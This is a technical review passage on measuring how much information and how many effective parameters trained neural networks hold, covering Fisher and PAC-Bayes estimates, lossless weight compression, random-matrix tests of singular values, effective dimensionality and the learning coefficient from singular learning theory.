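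In a small version of the AlexNet image classifier trained on 30,000 images, replacing all the true labels with random ones raised the information in the weights by about 3 nats per image, or 90,000 nats in total. The layer sizes imply about 1.4 million weights, so memorising every label took about 0.065 nats (0.09 bits) per weight. The information needed to fit random labels grew in proportion to the number of images, whereas for true labels it levelled off. This is good evidence that the measure depends on what a network has learned rather than on its size.

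This measure doesn't show how many weights held the information. The prior adds an arbitrary constant, so only differences between networks are meaningful. Achille and Soatto also applied the same level of noise to every weight in a filter (a group of weights that together detect one pattern), so the experiment couldn't distinguish a filter's important weights from its unused ones.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, used a simpler estimate. They assumed bell curves of the same shape for *P* and *Q*, which leaves the distance the weights have moved from a reference point, weighted by the Fisher information:

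*n*(θ − θ₀)ᵀ*F*(θ − θ₀).

Here *n* is the number of examples, θ the list of trained weights and θ₀ the reference point. The result is only proportional to the information, so it does not give an amount in nats. Its advantage is that it stays the same when the weights and the reference point are rescaled in the same way.

As a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs trained on MNIST, this estimate rose quickly and then fell slowly. This happened with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid neurons, whereas the compression of activations depends on the type of neuron. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was higher when more of the labels were wrong. When Wang and colleagues used the information as a penalty in training a larger classifier, its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.0% to 80.2%.

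They also found that wider networks had less information, even though 32 hidden neurons were nearly enough to fit the training data. This is only weak evidence that extra weights add no information, because the terms they dropped are constant only for a fixed number of weights. Unless *P* and *Q* have equal variances, those terms grow as the network widens.

The two groups' results on batch size don't fully agree. Achille and colleagues found that smaller batches left ResNet-18, a standard classifier, with less total Fisher information after 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found that information was lowest at a batch size of 16 and higher at smaller and larger sizes. The first group's measure is a sum of curvatures, while the second's also depends on distance, so they can respond differently to batch size. Achille and colleagues also found less Fisher information in networks trained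 on fewer classes, as expected if it reflects the difficulty of the task.

In *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, Bernstein and Yue (2021) defined information without using curvature. Their measure is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that randomly chosen weights fit all the training labels, so the information is lower when more settings of the weights fit. If one random setting in a million fits, the information is 13.8 nats.

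Reordering neurons produces some of these extra solutions, but far too few. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! orderings, which reduce the information by about 5,900 nats, while a million 16-bit weights can hold 11 million nats. Bernstein and Yue instead considered infinitely wide networks, whose outputs under random weights follow a multivariate normal distribution. The network gets every label right when each output has the correct sign, and they could estimate the probability of this by sampling.

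They applied the method to networks of two and seven layers that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even. The limits on test error were loose but better than chance, and they fell as the number of training examples grew. For random labels the limit was worse than chance, as it should be. Since the information is finite and the number of weights is infinite, the average information per weight is zero. This result applies to typical solutions in an idealised network. It does not show how information is distributed in a network trained by gradient descent.

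### Estimates for language models

For language models, recent work has estimated the total information from the course of training. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each piece of text using the current model's predictions, which takes as many nats as the model's loss on it. Both then train on that piece. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. Subtracting the cost of sending the same text with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

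Σ (loss on each token when first seen − final model's loss on that token).

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied this to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights, at about 20 training tokens per weight. For *N* weights, the estimate grew as roughly 600,000 × √*N* bits, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. That formula gives about 72 bits per weight for the smallest model and 5.5 for the largest. Storing each weight in 4 bits takes fewer bits in total throughout this range. The estimate should fall below 4 bits per weight somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights, beyond any model they measured.

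The trend therefore suggests that larger models hold less information per weight, but the values for the measured models are too high to show that most weights are idle. They may also be overestimates. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the subtraction doesn't give a strict upper limit. They compared it with a more rigorous method, in which a model learns from text generated by another model. In tests on models of up to 160 million weights, the subtraction usually gave a result several times larger. If its result were four times too large for Pythia, the curves would cross at about 1.4 billion weights.

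Weights can also have a short description without being tolerant to noise. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of a game and the training procedure are short, so a short program can in principle regenerate all of AlphaZero's weights, but adding noise to those weights could still make it play worse.

Curvature gives more direct evidence about tolerance. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues found that the curvature was close to zero in most directions and large in only a few. They argue that larger models should therefore need fewer bits per weight for the same loss, although they measured the curvature of only this model. Some of the curvatures were negative, so they had to shift all of them upwards before applying the theory, which assumes that none are negative. Each direction is also a combination of many weights,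 so a network with large curvature in only a few directions could still depend on nearly every weight, if each of those directions involves nearly all of them.

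## Randomness in the stored numbers

Measuring a weight's tolerance to noise requires running the network on data. Two other kinds of test take less computation and use only the stored numbers. One finds the smallest file that can store the weights exactly. The other looks for patterns across a whole weight matrix that would rarely occur by chance. Researchers have used both to estimate how much information weights hold, but neither measures how many weights matter.

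### The entropy of a stored weight

Most recent language models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit gives the sign *s*, 8 give the exponent *e* and 7 give the mantissa *m*. The weight equals

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × 1.*m*,

where 1.*m* is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. The weight 1.5 × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0117, has sign 0, exponent 120 and mantissa 1000000. The exponent sets a weight's rough size, and the mantissa fills in the detail.

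Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of each part of the stored weights in several language models. The sign and mantissa had nearly their full 1 and 7 bits of entropy, but the exponent had only about 2.6 of its 8. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. The researchers gave the common exponents short codes, which let them store each weight in about 11 bits and recover the original 16 exactly. This shrank Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, from 812 to 551 gigabytes without changing its outputs.

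Later measurements gave similar results. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZIPSERV*, found exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits, which makes the total about 10.6 bits per weight. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, measured a total of 11 to 12 bits in models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They also built a compression code that comes within 0.01 to 0.1 bits of the theoretical limit.

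Tan and colleagues call this entropy the "intrinsic information content" of the weights. It is useful for storage because it gives the length of the shortest file that a code treating each weight separately can produce. It doesn't measure what the network has learned, because random starting weights have almost the same entropy. If weights are random draws from a bell curve, the entropy of each part follows from the shape of the curve and hardly depends on its width. The table compares these values with measurements of trained models in *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026).

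| Part of the weight | Bits stored | Entropy in trained models | Entropy of bell-curve draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Exponent | 8 | 2.69–3.35 | 2.54 |
| Mantissa | 7 | about 6.97 | 6.97 |
| Sum | 16 | 10.7–11.3 | 10.5 |

The exponents of the trained models have slightly more entropy, probably because the measurements pool matrices whose weights have different spreads. Single matrices match a bell curve more closely. Fan and colleagues examined 3,875 of them and found that seven consecutive exponents covered 97.1% of the weights on average, compared with 97% to 98% for a bell curve. A file that needs 10.6 bits per weight could therefore hold either a trained model or an untrained one.

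The figure also depends on the number format. Tan and colleagues found that the stored size of plain 4-bit versions of the models was up to 6 to 10 times the entropy of their weights, which implies as little as 0.4 to 0.7 bits per weight. For AWQ, a 4-bit method that gives each small group of weights its own scale, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.3, or more than 3 bits per weight. Rounding can thus reduce the entropy of a model's weights from 12 bits each to less than 1 without further training.

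Low entropy doesn't make weights dispensable either. The majority neuron described earlier has three weights, all equal to 1, so their entropy is zero, yet the neuron needs all three. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) compares an entropy of about 10 to 12 bits per weight with an estimate that GPT-style models memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, but the entropy describes the weights' digits rather than how much training data the model has memorised.

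### Digits that can change without harm

The mantissa is hard to compress because its digits are nearly random, but those digits may still be useless to the network. Researchers can test whether a network uses a digit by overwriting it and checking whether the network performs worse.

Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, cite tests of this kind on ten models, most of them small or old by current standards. The models stored each weight in 32 bits, and between 19 and 27 low-order bits could take arbitrary values without degrading performance. The 32-bit format has the same sign and exponent bits as bfloat16 but a 23-bit mantissa. Overwriting 19 bits leaves four bits of the mantissa, enough to fix the weight to within about 6%. Overwriting 27 destroys the whole mantissa and half of the exponent, leaving only the sign and a very rough range of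 sizes.

Bfloat16 is the 32-bit format without its last 16 bits. In a network that tolerates the loss of the last 19 bits, the last 3 of the 7 mantissa bits in bfloat16 would also be useless, although they would add almost 3 bits to the measured entropy. This would not make the weights themselves uninformative, because every weight could still matter through its sign and leading digits.

These counts may not carry over to large language models. Fan and colleagues cite a case in which reducing a language model's weights to 8 bits, by a method considered robust, lowered performance by up to 11.1% on a test of reasoning over long texts, so at least some of the lower digits were useful in that model.

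### Singular values and the predictions of chance

A matrix can contain a pattern that no single weight reveals. To look for one, researchers write the matrix as a sum of simple parts,

*W* = ν₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + ν₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a direction in the layer's input, and the matching *u* is a direction in its output. All have length 1, the *v*'s are perpendicular to one another, and so are the *u*'s. The layer stretches the part of the input along *v* by a factor of ν, the singular value. A matrix has as many singular values as it has rows or columns, whichever is fewer.

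The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Setting the smaller one to zero makes every entry 1.5. This changes all four weights but makes none of them zero, so counting important singular values is not the same as counting important weights.

Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of a matrix that contains no pattern. Suppose a large matrix has *n* rows and *m* columns, with *m* no greater than *n*, and that each weight is an independent random draw with mean zero and variance σ². Nearly all the singular values then lie between ν₋ = σ(√*n* − √*m*) and ν₊ = σ(√*n* + √*m*). They follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, whose density is

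*p*(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²*m*ν).

Before training, a layer of 512 by 512 weights with a variance of 1/512 has singular values between 0 and 2. If the trained layer has a singular value of 5, training almost certainly produced it.

The Porter–Thomas test applies the same idea to the directions. In a random matrix, the *m* entries of a vector *v* behave like draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√*m*. The test compares the actual entries with that curve and gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the entries are random. For random vectors the p-values average 0.5, and a value near zero is evidence of structure.

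Another test uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values. Very small gaps are rare in a random matrix. When the gaps are scaled to have an average of 1, their density at size *s* is close to (π*s*/2) exp(−π*s*²/4).

### Image classifiers

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied these tests to small image classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10 and to published versions of AlexNet and VGG, two large networks trained on ImageNet. The gaps between singular values were consistent with randomness in every layer tested, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.99. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, most singular values of the second hidden layer still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, and a few were larger than the curve allows. The singular vectors were also consistent with randomness, except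 those belonging to the largest singular values. Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of the weights stay random and that a few large singular values and their vectors contain what the network has learned.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than others. Thamm and colleagues also trained one version of the network whose weights barely moved and another whose weights moved a great deal. The gaps looked random in both, so the gap test reveals little about how far training has changed a network. The researchers also fitted the Marchenko–Pastur curve's variance and upper edge to the trained matrix, which made the curve easier to match than the purely theoretical one. The Porter–Thomas test gives better evidence because its results differed between the networks.

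The number of singular values that stand out varies widely. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) counted the singular values above the upper edge in small classifiers. In one AlexNet layer trained on CIFAR-10, 10 of 4,096 were above it. In the first layer of a simpler network, 226 or 260 of 1,024 were, depending on how they located the edge. When the same network learned the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, the count fell to about 50.

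These classifiers seem to have a random-looking bulk of singular values, with some larger values outside it. Martin and Mahoney had argued that in the best modern networks the singular values trail off in a power law, with no particular size that separates pattern from noise. But when Thamm and colleagues tested eight of the classifiers' weight matrices, they could rule out a power law in six.

### Deleting singular values

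The same team tested whether the bulk affects accuracy in a companion paper, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 after shuffling none, some or all of the labels, then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and tracked accuracy.

In a network trained with the true labels, training accuracy depended only on the largest singular values of the first layer. That layer had 1,024 singular values, and the vectors of the largest 14.3% deviated from randomness. In AlexNet and VGG, test accuracy also depended only on the largest singular values.

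Storing that layer's 146 largest singular values with both sets of vectors takes about 600,000 numbers, which is 19% of its roughly 3.1 million weights rather than 14.3%. A layer rebuilt from those numbers will normally have 3.1 million non-zero weights again, so this evidence would justify removing few of them individually.

In one layer of a small AlexNet trained on true labels, training accuracy held up until about 90% of the singular values were removed. When all the labels were random, it fell sharply after about 30% were removed. The network had therefore memorised the random labels largely in singular values of intermediate size. Staats and colleagues write that these values were important "even though they correspond to random singular vectors". If they had relied on the Porter–Thomas test alone, they would have classed much of what this network had learned as noise.

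When 40% of the training labels were wrong, removing about 90% of the singular values from a fully connected network raised its test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points, presumably by erasing memorised errors. The benefit disappeared when the researchers kept training the network long after it had fitted every label. They think the general rule and the memorised errors had by then mixed in the same singular values. If so, the boundary between information and noise depends on how long training lasts and can disappear altogether.

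### Small singular values in transformers

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer's layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four weight matrices, called query, key, value and attention-output. The feed-forward part has an up-projection, which turns each list of activations into a longer one, and a down-projection, which shortens it again.

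*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), a later paper by the same team, overturned the rule that only large singular values matter. It examined Google's BERT, a Pythia model with 410 million weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Many singular values of the query, key and value matrices lay above the Marchenko–Pastur range, which is the range expected by chance. Those of the attention-output matrices mostly stayed within it. The up-projections of all three models had singular values both above and below the range.

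To check whether the outliers reflected the data, the researchers compared each *v* with the main directions in which the layer's input activations vary. They scored each *v* from 0 to 1 by its best match. In one up-projection of BERT, the score exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the range of singular values and dropped considerably in between. A random direction in 768 dimensions would score a little over 0.1.

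They then divided the singular values of the Pythia model into ten equal groups by size. For one type of matrix at a time, they deleted one group throughout the model and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly in every type of matrix. In the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting groups from the middle. Deleting middle groups from the query, key and value matrices also raised perplexity. The conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS, 2025) concludes that singular values outside the random range matter far more than those inside it.

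A small singular value can matter for two reasons. First, it can be a sign of training if the matrix isn't square. In a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest, so a value near zero means that training has weakened the layer's response to one direction relative to the others. In a square random matrix, values near zero are expected. Second, the layer's input may be large along that direction. If activations typically have a size of 20 along one direction and 1 along another, a singular value of 0.2 in the first produces an output of 4, while a singular value of 1 in the second produces an output of only 1. Removing the smallest singular values first would therefore discard the stronger signal before the weaker one.

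These parts form at different times during training. In one block of the Pythia model, the directions with large singular values had begun to line up with the activations by step 1,000 of 143,000. In the down-projection, the directions with the smallest singular values did so only late in training, so a test on a model whose training stopped early could miss these smallest directions.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, makes the small singular values even more important. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation between five runs, but deleting the same tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential. This may explain why one earlier group, which had fine-tuned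 its models first, found small singular values essential, while another, which had not, improved models by removing them.

The researchers warn that compressing a model this way could also undo alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developers intend. This is plausible because alignment is often a form of fine-tuning, but their experiment tested only accuracy on one set of questions.

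The results for classifiers and transformers are compatible. In both, the singular values that stood out from the random prediction mattered most to ordinary performance. The classifiers' small singular values fell within the random range, but some of the transformers' fell below it.

### Why random-looking weights can hold information

A high p-value shows only that a particular test found no departure from randomness. An extreme example is a message in bits that has been encrypted with a key of coin tosses of the same length, by flipping each bit of the message where the key has a 1. The result has exactly the statistics of coin tosses, so no test on it alone can detect the message, but anyone with the key can recover every bit.

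The tests also leave out the other layers that a weight matrix works with. For example, two consecutive linear layers with matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ compute exactly the same function if a random rotation *R* is added between them, so that *W*₁ becomes *RW*₁ and *W*₂ becomes *W*₂*R*ᵀ, because the second layer undoes the rotation. But the first layer's output directions are now random, so they would pass the Porter–Thomas test whatever the layer had learned. The singular values stay the same, so the Marchenko–Pastur comparison could still reveal a pattern here.

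Thamm and colleagues give an example in which both tests fail. Suppose a network with random weights labels a set of data, and a second network of the same design learns those labels so well that it ends up with the same weights. Everything in the second network comes from the data, but its weights are statistically identical to random draws. They argue that the tests work for image classifiers because the rules those networks learn appear as a few strong patterns on top of the random starting weights.

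Weak learned patterns can also go undetected. Nishikawa and colleagues treat a trained matrix as the sum of a learned part and random noise. Under the theorem they use, if the noise in a large square matrix has singular values from 0 to 2, a learned pattern produces a singular value outside that range only if its own is above 1. Suppose a 512 by 512 weight matrix with such noise contains a pattern with a singular value of 0.9. An input of length 1 along the pattern's *v* produces an output of 0.9 along its *u*, where the noise typically contributes about 0.04. The next layer could easily use this signal, although no singular value would stand out.

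The network whose weights barely moved reached 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 55.2% for a normally trained network, but its weights were also indistinguishable from random in the tests. When Thamm and colleagues put the starting weights back into its second hidden layer, accuracy fell to 42.3%. The change in that layer therefore added about eight percentage points, yet was too small for the tests to detect. The researchers did find structure in the difference between the trained and starting weights, but calculating that difference requires a copy of the starting weights.

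Weights can matter even when they are random. In an appendix to *Small Singular Values Matter*, the researchers froze the first two layers of a classifier at their random starting values and trained only the later ones. The network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% when every layer was trained. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing, because its later layers had learned to depend on the details of what the random layers passed on.

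## Flat directions and the effective number of parameters

If a network with a million weights has 990,000 flat directions, in one sense it has only 10,000 parameters. Researchers first counted the directions that aren't flat by measuring the curvature of the loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, uses the volume of good weight settings instead, because curvature can give the wrong answer in neural networks.

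### Effective dimensionality

The Hessian is the table of curvatures, and its entry for weights *i* and *j* is the second derivative ∂²*L*/∂*w*ᵢ∂*w*ⱼ. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. In the earlier example, two weights affect the loss only through their sum, and each has a curvature of 100, so all four entries of their Hessian are 100. The eigenvalues are 200, for raising both weights equally, and 0, for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount.

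In 1992 David MacKay used a formula that turns the eigenvalues *h*ᵢ into a count, the effective dimensionality:

*N* = Σ *h*ᵢ/(*h*ᵢ + *z*).

A direction adds about 1 to the effective dimensionality if its curvature is far above the constant *z*, and about 0 if its curvature is far below *z*. With *z* = 1, the pair of weights has an effective dimensionality of 200/201, or about 0.995.

The formula is closely related to noise tolerance. If *z* is β/*v*, then *h*/(*h* + *z*) is the fraction by which the best noise variance is smaller than the prior variance *v*. The effective dimensionality therefore measures how many directions the training data have constrained.

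Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) applied the measure to modern networks in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. They began with a classifier of 2,181 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, half the norm of the weight vector, along the 500 flattest directions left every label unchanged. Moving them only 0.1 along the three steepest directions noticeably shifted the boundary between the classes. In a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 weights, moves that avoided the 200 steepest directions changed fewer than 1% of the classifications.

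They then trained versions of ResNet-18 with different widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, widening them further reduced both the test loss and the effective dimensionality, which had a correlation of 0.94 among these networks. This suggested that larger networks find simpler solutions, a view that Wilson later developed. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the logarithm of a simple measure of the weights' size predicted the test loss equally well and the test error better.

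### The objection about 100 eigenvalues

A full-size ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 11 million eigenvalues. Maddox and colleagues estimated only the 100 or so largest. They acknowledge in an appendix that leaving out the small eigenvalues biases the estimates somewhat, but argue that these would contribute negligibly. Critics doubt that 100 or so eigenvalues are enough to estimate the effective number of parameters, because they expect a network to need more than 100 directions to recognise 100 kinds of object.

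The critics are right about the arithmetic. Each term in the sum is less than 1, so 100 eigenvalues cannot give a count above 100. If each of the 11 million other eigenvalues were only a thousandth of *z*, together they would add about 11,000 to the count.

The cut-off at 100 eigenvalues is a particular problem for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) reported that a classifier has about as many unusually steep directions as classes. The 100 largest eigenvalues may therefore cover those directions and little else. If so, the measured effective number of parameters might have fallen with width only because these directions became less steep.

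Maddox and colleagues also computed every eigenvalue for networks of up to 6,000 weights that learned to separate two spirals. The effective dimensionality was highest in the narrowest networks, then declined slowly or stayed about level as width increased. This supports the claim that effective dimensionality doesn't grow with width, but only for very small networks and an easy task.

In *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) estimated the whole sum from random samples, without computing individual eigenvalues. They rescaled the weights so that each had a curvature of 1, then looked for the *z* that made the training data most probable.

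| Network and data | Weights | *z* | Effective dimensionality | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 29,226 | about 5.5 | about 1,300 | 4.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11 million | about 10,000 | about 700 | 0.006% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25 million | about 100 | about 100,000 | 0.4% |

The count for ResNet-18 is seven times the maximum that 100 eigenvalues could give, but it is still a tiny fraction of the weights. The objection therefore invalidates the 2020 numbers but does not show that most directions matter.

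These counts also depend heavily on *z*. With this scaling, the eigenvalues add up to the number of weights, and each eigenvalue *h* adds at most *h*/*z* to the count. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights and its *z* was 10,000, so its count could not have been above 1,100. For ResNet-50, *z* was still drifting down when the computing budget ran out, and a lower *z* would give a higher count.

Language models may have no natural threshold separating steep directions from flat ones. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of the one-billion-weight Pythia model. They used the Fisher information in place of the Hessian and measured it on a task of closing nested brackets. The eigenvalues had no gap between steep and flat directions. Over part of the range,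 lowering the threshold 100-fold raised the count of steep directions about 16-fold, so a count for this model means little without its threshold.

### Flat directions during training

A direction that is flat at the end of training may still have been important to learning. Gur-Ari found that the gradient of the loss soon lies mostly along the sharpest directions, and suggested that learning might take place there. Later experiments are evidence against this. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes networks that trained normally for a while and then took steps only along certain directions. The training loss stopped falling if those were the sharpest directions, but fell as it would have in ordinary training if they were the remaining ones.

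*BSFA* (2025) reports a related test in which researchers changed the step size separately for the two groups of directions after 4,000 steps. Changing it for the steepest directions had little effect on training speed, but changing it for the rest had a marked effect.

Gradient descent can fail to make progress on a steep slope because it overshoots. If the loss along a direction is ½*hw*², a step with learning rate η replaces *w* with (1 − η*h*)*w*. When η*h* is 2, the weight alternates between *w* and −*w*, so the loss never falls even though the slope stays large.

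A large move along a low-curvature direction can also change the loss as much as a small move along a high-curvature one. Moving 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 100 changes the loss by 0.5, and so does moving 10 along a direction with a curvature of 0.01. Small errors along a low-curvature direction have little effect on the loss, but undoing everything that training changed in that direction could still raise it substantially.

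### Why curvature fails

Rescaling weights changes the effective dimensionality, just as it changes the information in each weight. In the earlier example of two linear neurons in a row, with weights *a* and *b* and a loss of ½(*ab* − 1)², the Hessian has eigenvalues of 0 and *a*² + *b*² wherever *ab* = 1. With *z* = 1, the effective dimensionality is 0.67 when both weights are 1, but 0.99 when *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.1. Maddox and colleagues recognised this problem and compared only networks with the same parametrisation.

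A more basic failure occurs if the same two neurons must output zero, with a loss of *a*²*b*². The loss is zero whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, so the best settings form a cross. On one arm, at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At the centre both are 0, so the effective dimensionality is 0, even though moving both weights away from zero raises the loss. The Hessian misses this increase because it approximates the loss as a parabola in each direction, and the increase is not parabolic.

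Statisticians call a model singular if different settings of its parameters can give the same predictions, or if its Fisher information is zero in some directions. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to singular learning theory, explains that layered neural networks are singular, whereas standard linear regression is not. In singular models, the best settings often form connected lines or surfaces, and the usual formulas based on curvature fail where these cross.

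### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, replaced curvature with volume. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(*m*−1),

where *c* is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to settings near one particular minimum, such as the weights that training has found.

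Three loss functions, each with two weights, illustrate the formula. Both weights range from −1 to 1, so the possible settings form a square of area 4.

- For *a*² + *b*², the settings within ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1.
- For *a*², the weight *b* has no effect. The good settings form a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long, with area 4√ε, so λ is ½.
- For *a*²*b*², the condition is that |*ab*| is at most √ε. The good settings form a cross whose arms narrow towards their ends. Integration gives an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ is again ½, but the extra logarithm makes *m* equal to 2.

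| Loss | Eigenvalues at *a* = *b* = 0 | λ | Good share of the square, ε = 0.01 | Good share, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² + *b*² | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| *a*² | 2 and 0 | ½ | 10% | 1% |
| *a*²*b*² | 0 and 0 | ½ | 33% | 5.6% |

In a regular model with *d* weights, the learning coefficient λ is *d*/2, so doubling λ gives an effective number of parameters. This number is 2 for the first loss and 1 for each of the others, including at the centre of the cross, where curvature wrongly gives a count of zero. In a singular model, λ can be much lower than *d*/2. An unused direction adds nothing to λ, and a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds ¼ instead of ½.

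*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof by Lau and colleagues that smooth changes of coordinates, such as rescaling, leave the local learning coefficient unchanged. The coefficient can also reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

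### From volume to bits

As in Bernstein and Yue's measure, the information needed to specify a good setting is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to *V*(ε). It grows as λ log(1/ε).

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this idea to extend the theory of description length to singular models. With *n* examples, a tolerance of about 1/*n* is best, because there isn't enough data to support a finer distinction between settings. They proved that a code exists that describes the model and then the data in about λ ln *n* more nats than it takes to describe the data with its true probabilities. With a million examples, this excess is about 6,900 nats for a regular model with 1,000 weights, but about 690 nats for a model of the same size whose λ is only 50.

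The result also shows why more data can favour a more complex solution. Suppose one solution has a λ of 10, and another has a λ of 100 but predicts each example 0.1 nats better. The second solution takes 90 ln *n* more nats to describe, but its better predictions shorten the total by 0.1*n* nats. The simpler solution has the shorter total up to about 8,100 examples, after which the complex one does. This trade-off has a firm theoretical basis for Bayesian learning, but the evidence for gradient descent is only experimental.

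To get bits per weight, suppose a computer stores each of *d* weights on a grid with spacing *g*. One cell of the grid has volume *g*^*d*. If the volume of a cell may be as large as that of the good region, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, *g*^*d* = ε^λ. A weight with a range of about 1 has 1/*g* possible values, so it takes log₂(1/*g*) bits, which gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/*d*) log₂(1/ε).

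With a tolerance of 0.01, a regular model needs about 3.3 bits per weight, while a model whose λ is a tenth of the regular value needs about 0.33.

An ordinary grid may need more bits than this, because a cell can have the right volume but the wrong shape. For the loss *a*² with a tolerance of 0.0001, the strip of acceptable weights has the same area as a square with sides of 0.2, but is only 0.02 wide. Rounding to a grid of such squares could shift *a* by 0.1 and raise the loss to 0.01, 100 times the tolerance. To achieve the formula's saving, a compression method must use its bits for *a* and not *b*, which requires identifying the flat directions.

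### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues compared learning coefficients with compressibility in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats.

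They estimated the learning coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones. The sampler takes noisy steps that favour low loss, while a pull of strength γ keeps it near the starting point. The estimate is

*n*β × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights),

where *n*β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Without the pull, every direction with ordinary curvature would contribute ½, however steep it was, because a steeper direction keeps the samples correspondingly closer.

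The number of levels needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient over a wide range of checkpoints. After the researchers excluded checkpoints outside the linear range, the line fitted to each model had an R² of about 0.98. The estimated coefficient rose during training, smoothly in all but the smallest models, so later checkpoints needed more levels and were harder to compress. This supports the view that language models use more of their capacity as training continues, but it doesn't show what fraction they use.

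Other forms of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Models with higher coefficients also tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight, but the results were mixed when the noise was the same size on every weight. When the researchers removed attention heads at random, the loss curves were too irregular to compare.

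### How far the estimates can be trusted

An increase of 0.5 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, which is a lot of damage for a language model. The researchers chose this tolerance because the loss curves bent sharply near it, and they found similar patterns at other tolerances. But the number of levels that keeps the increase within 0.5 nats doesn't show how far a model can shrink without noticeable harm.

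The straight line is also weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests. The coefficient and the number of levels both rise during training, and two quantities that rise together can correlate closely even if neither determines the other. The formula predicts a straight line for bits, the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits use the number of levels itself, and the two can look alike over a narrow range.

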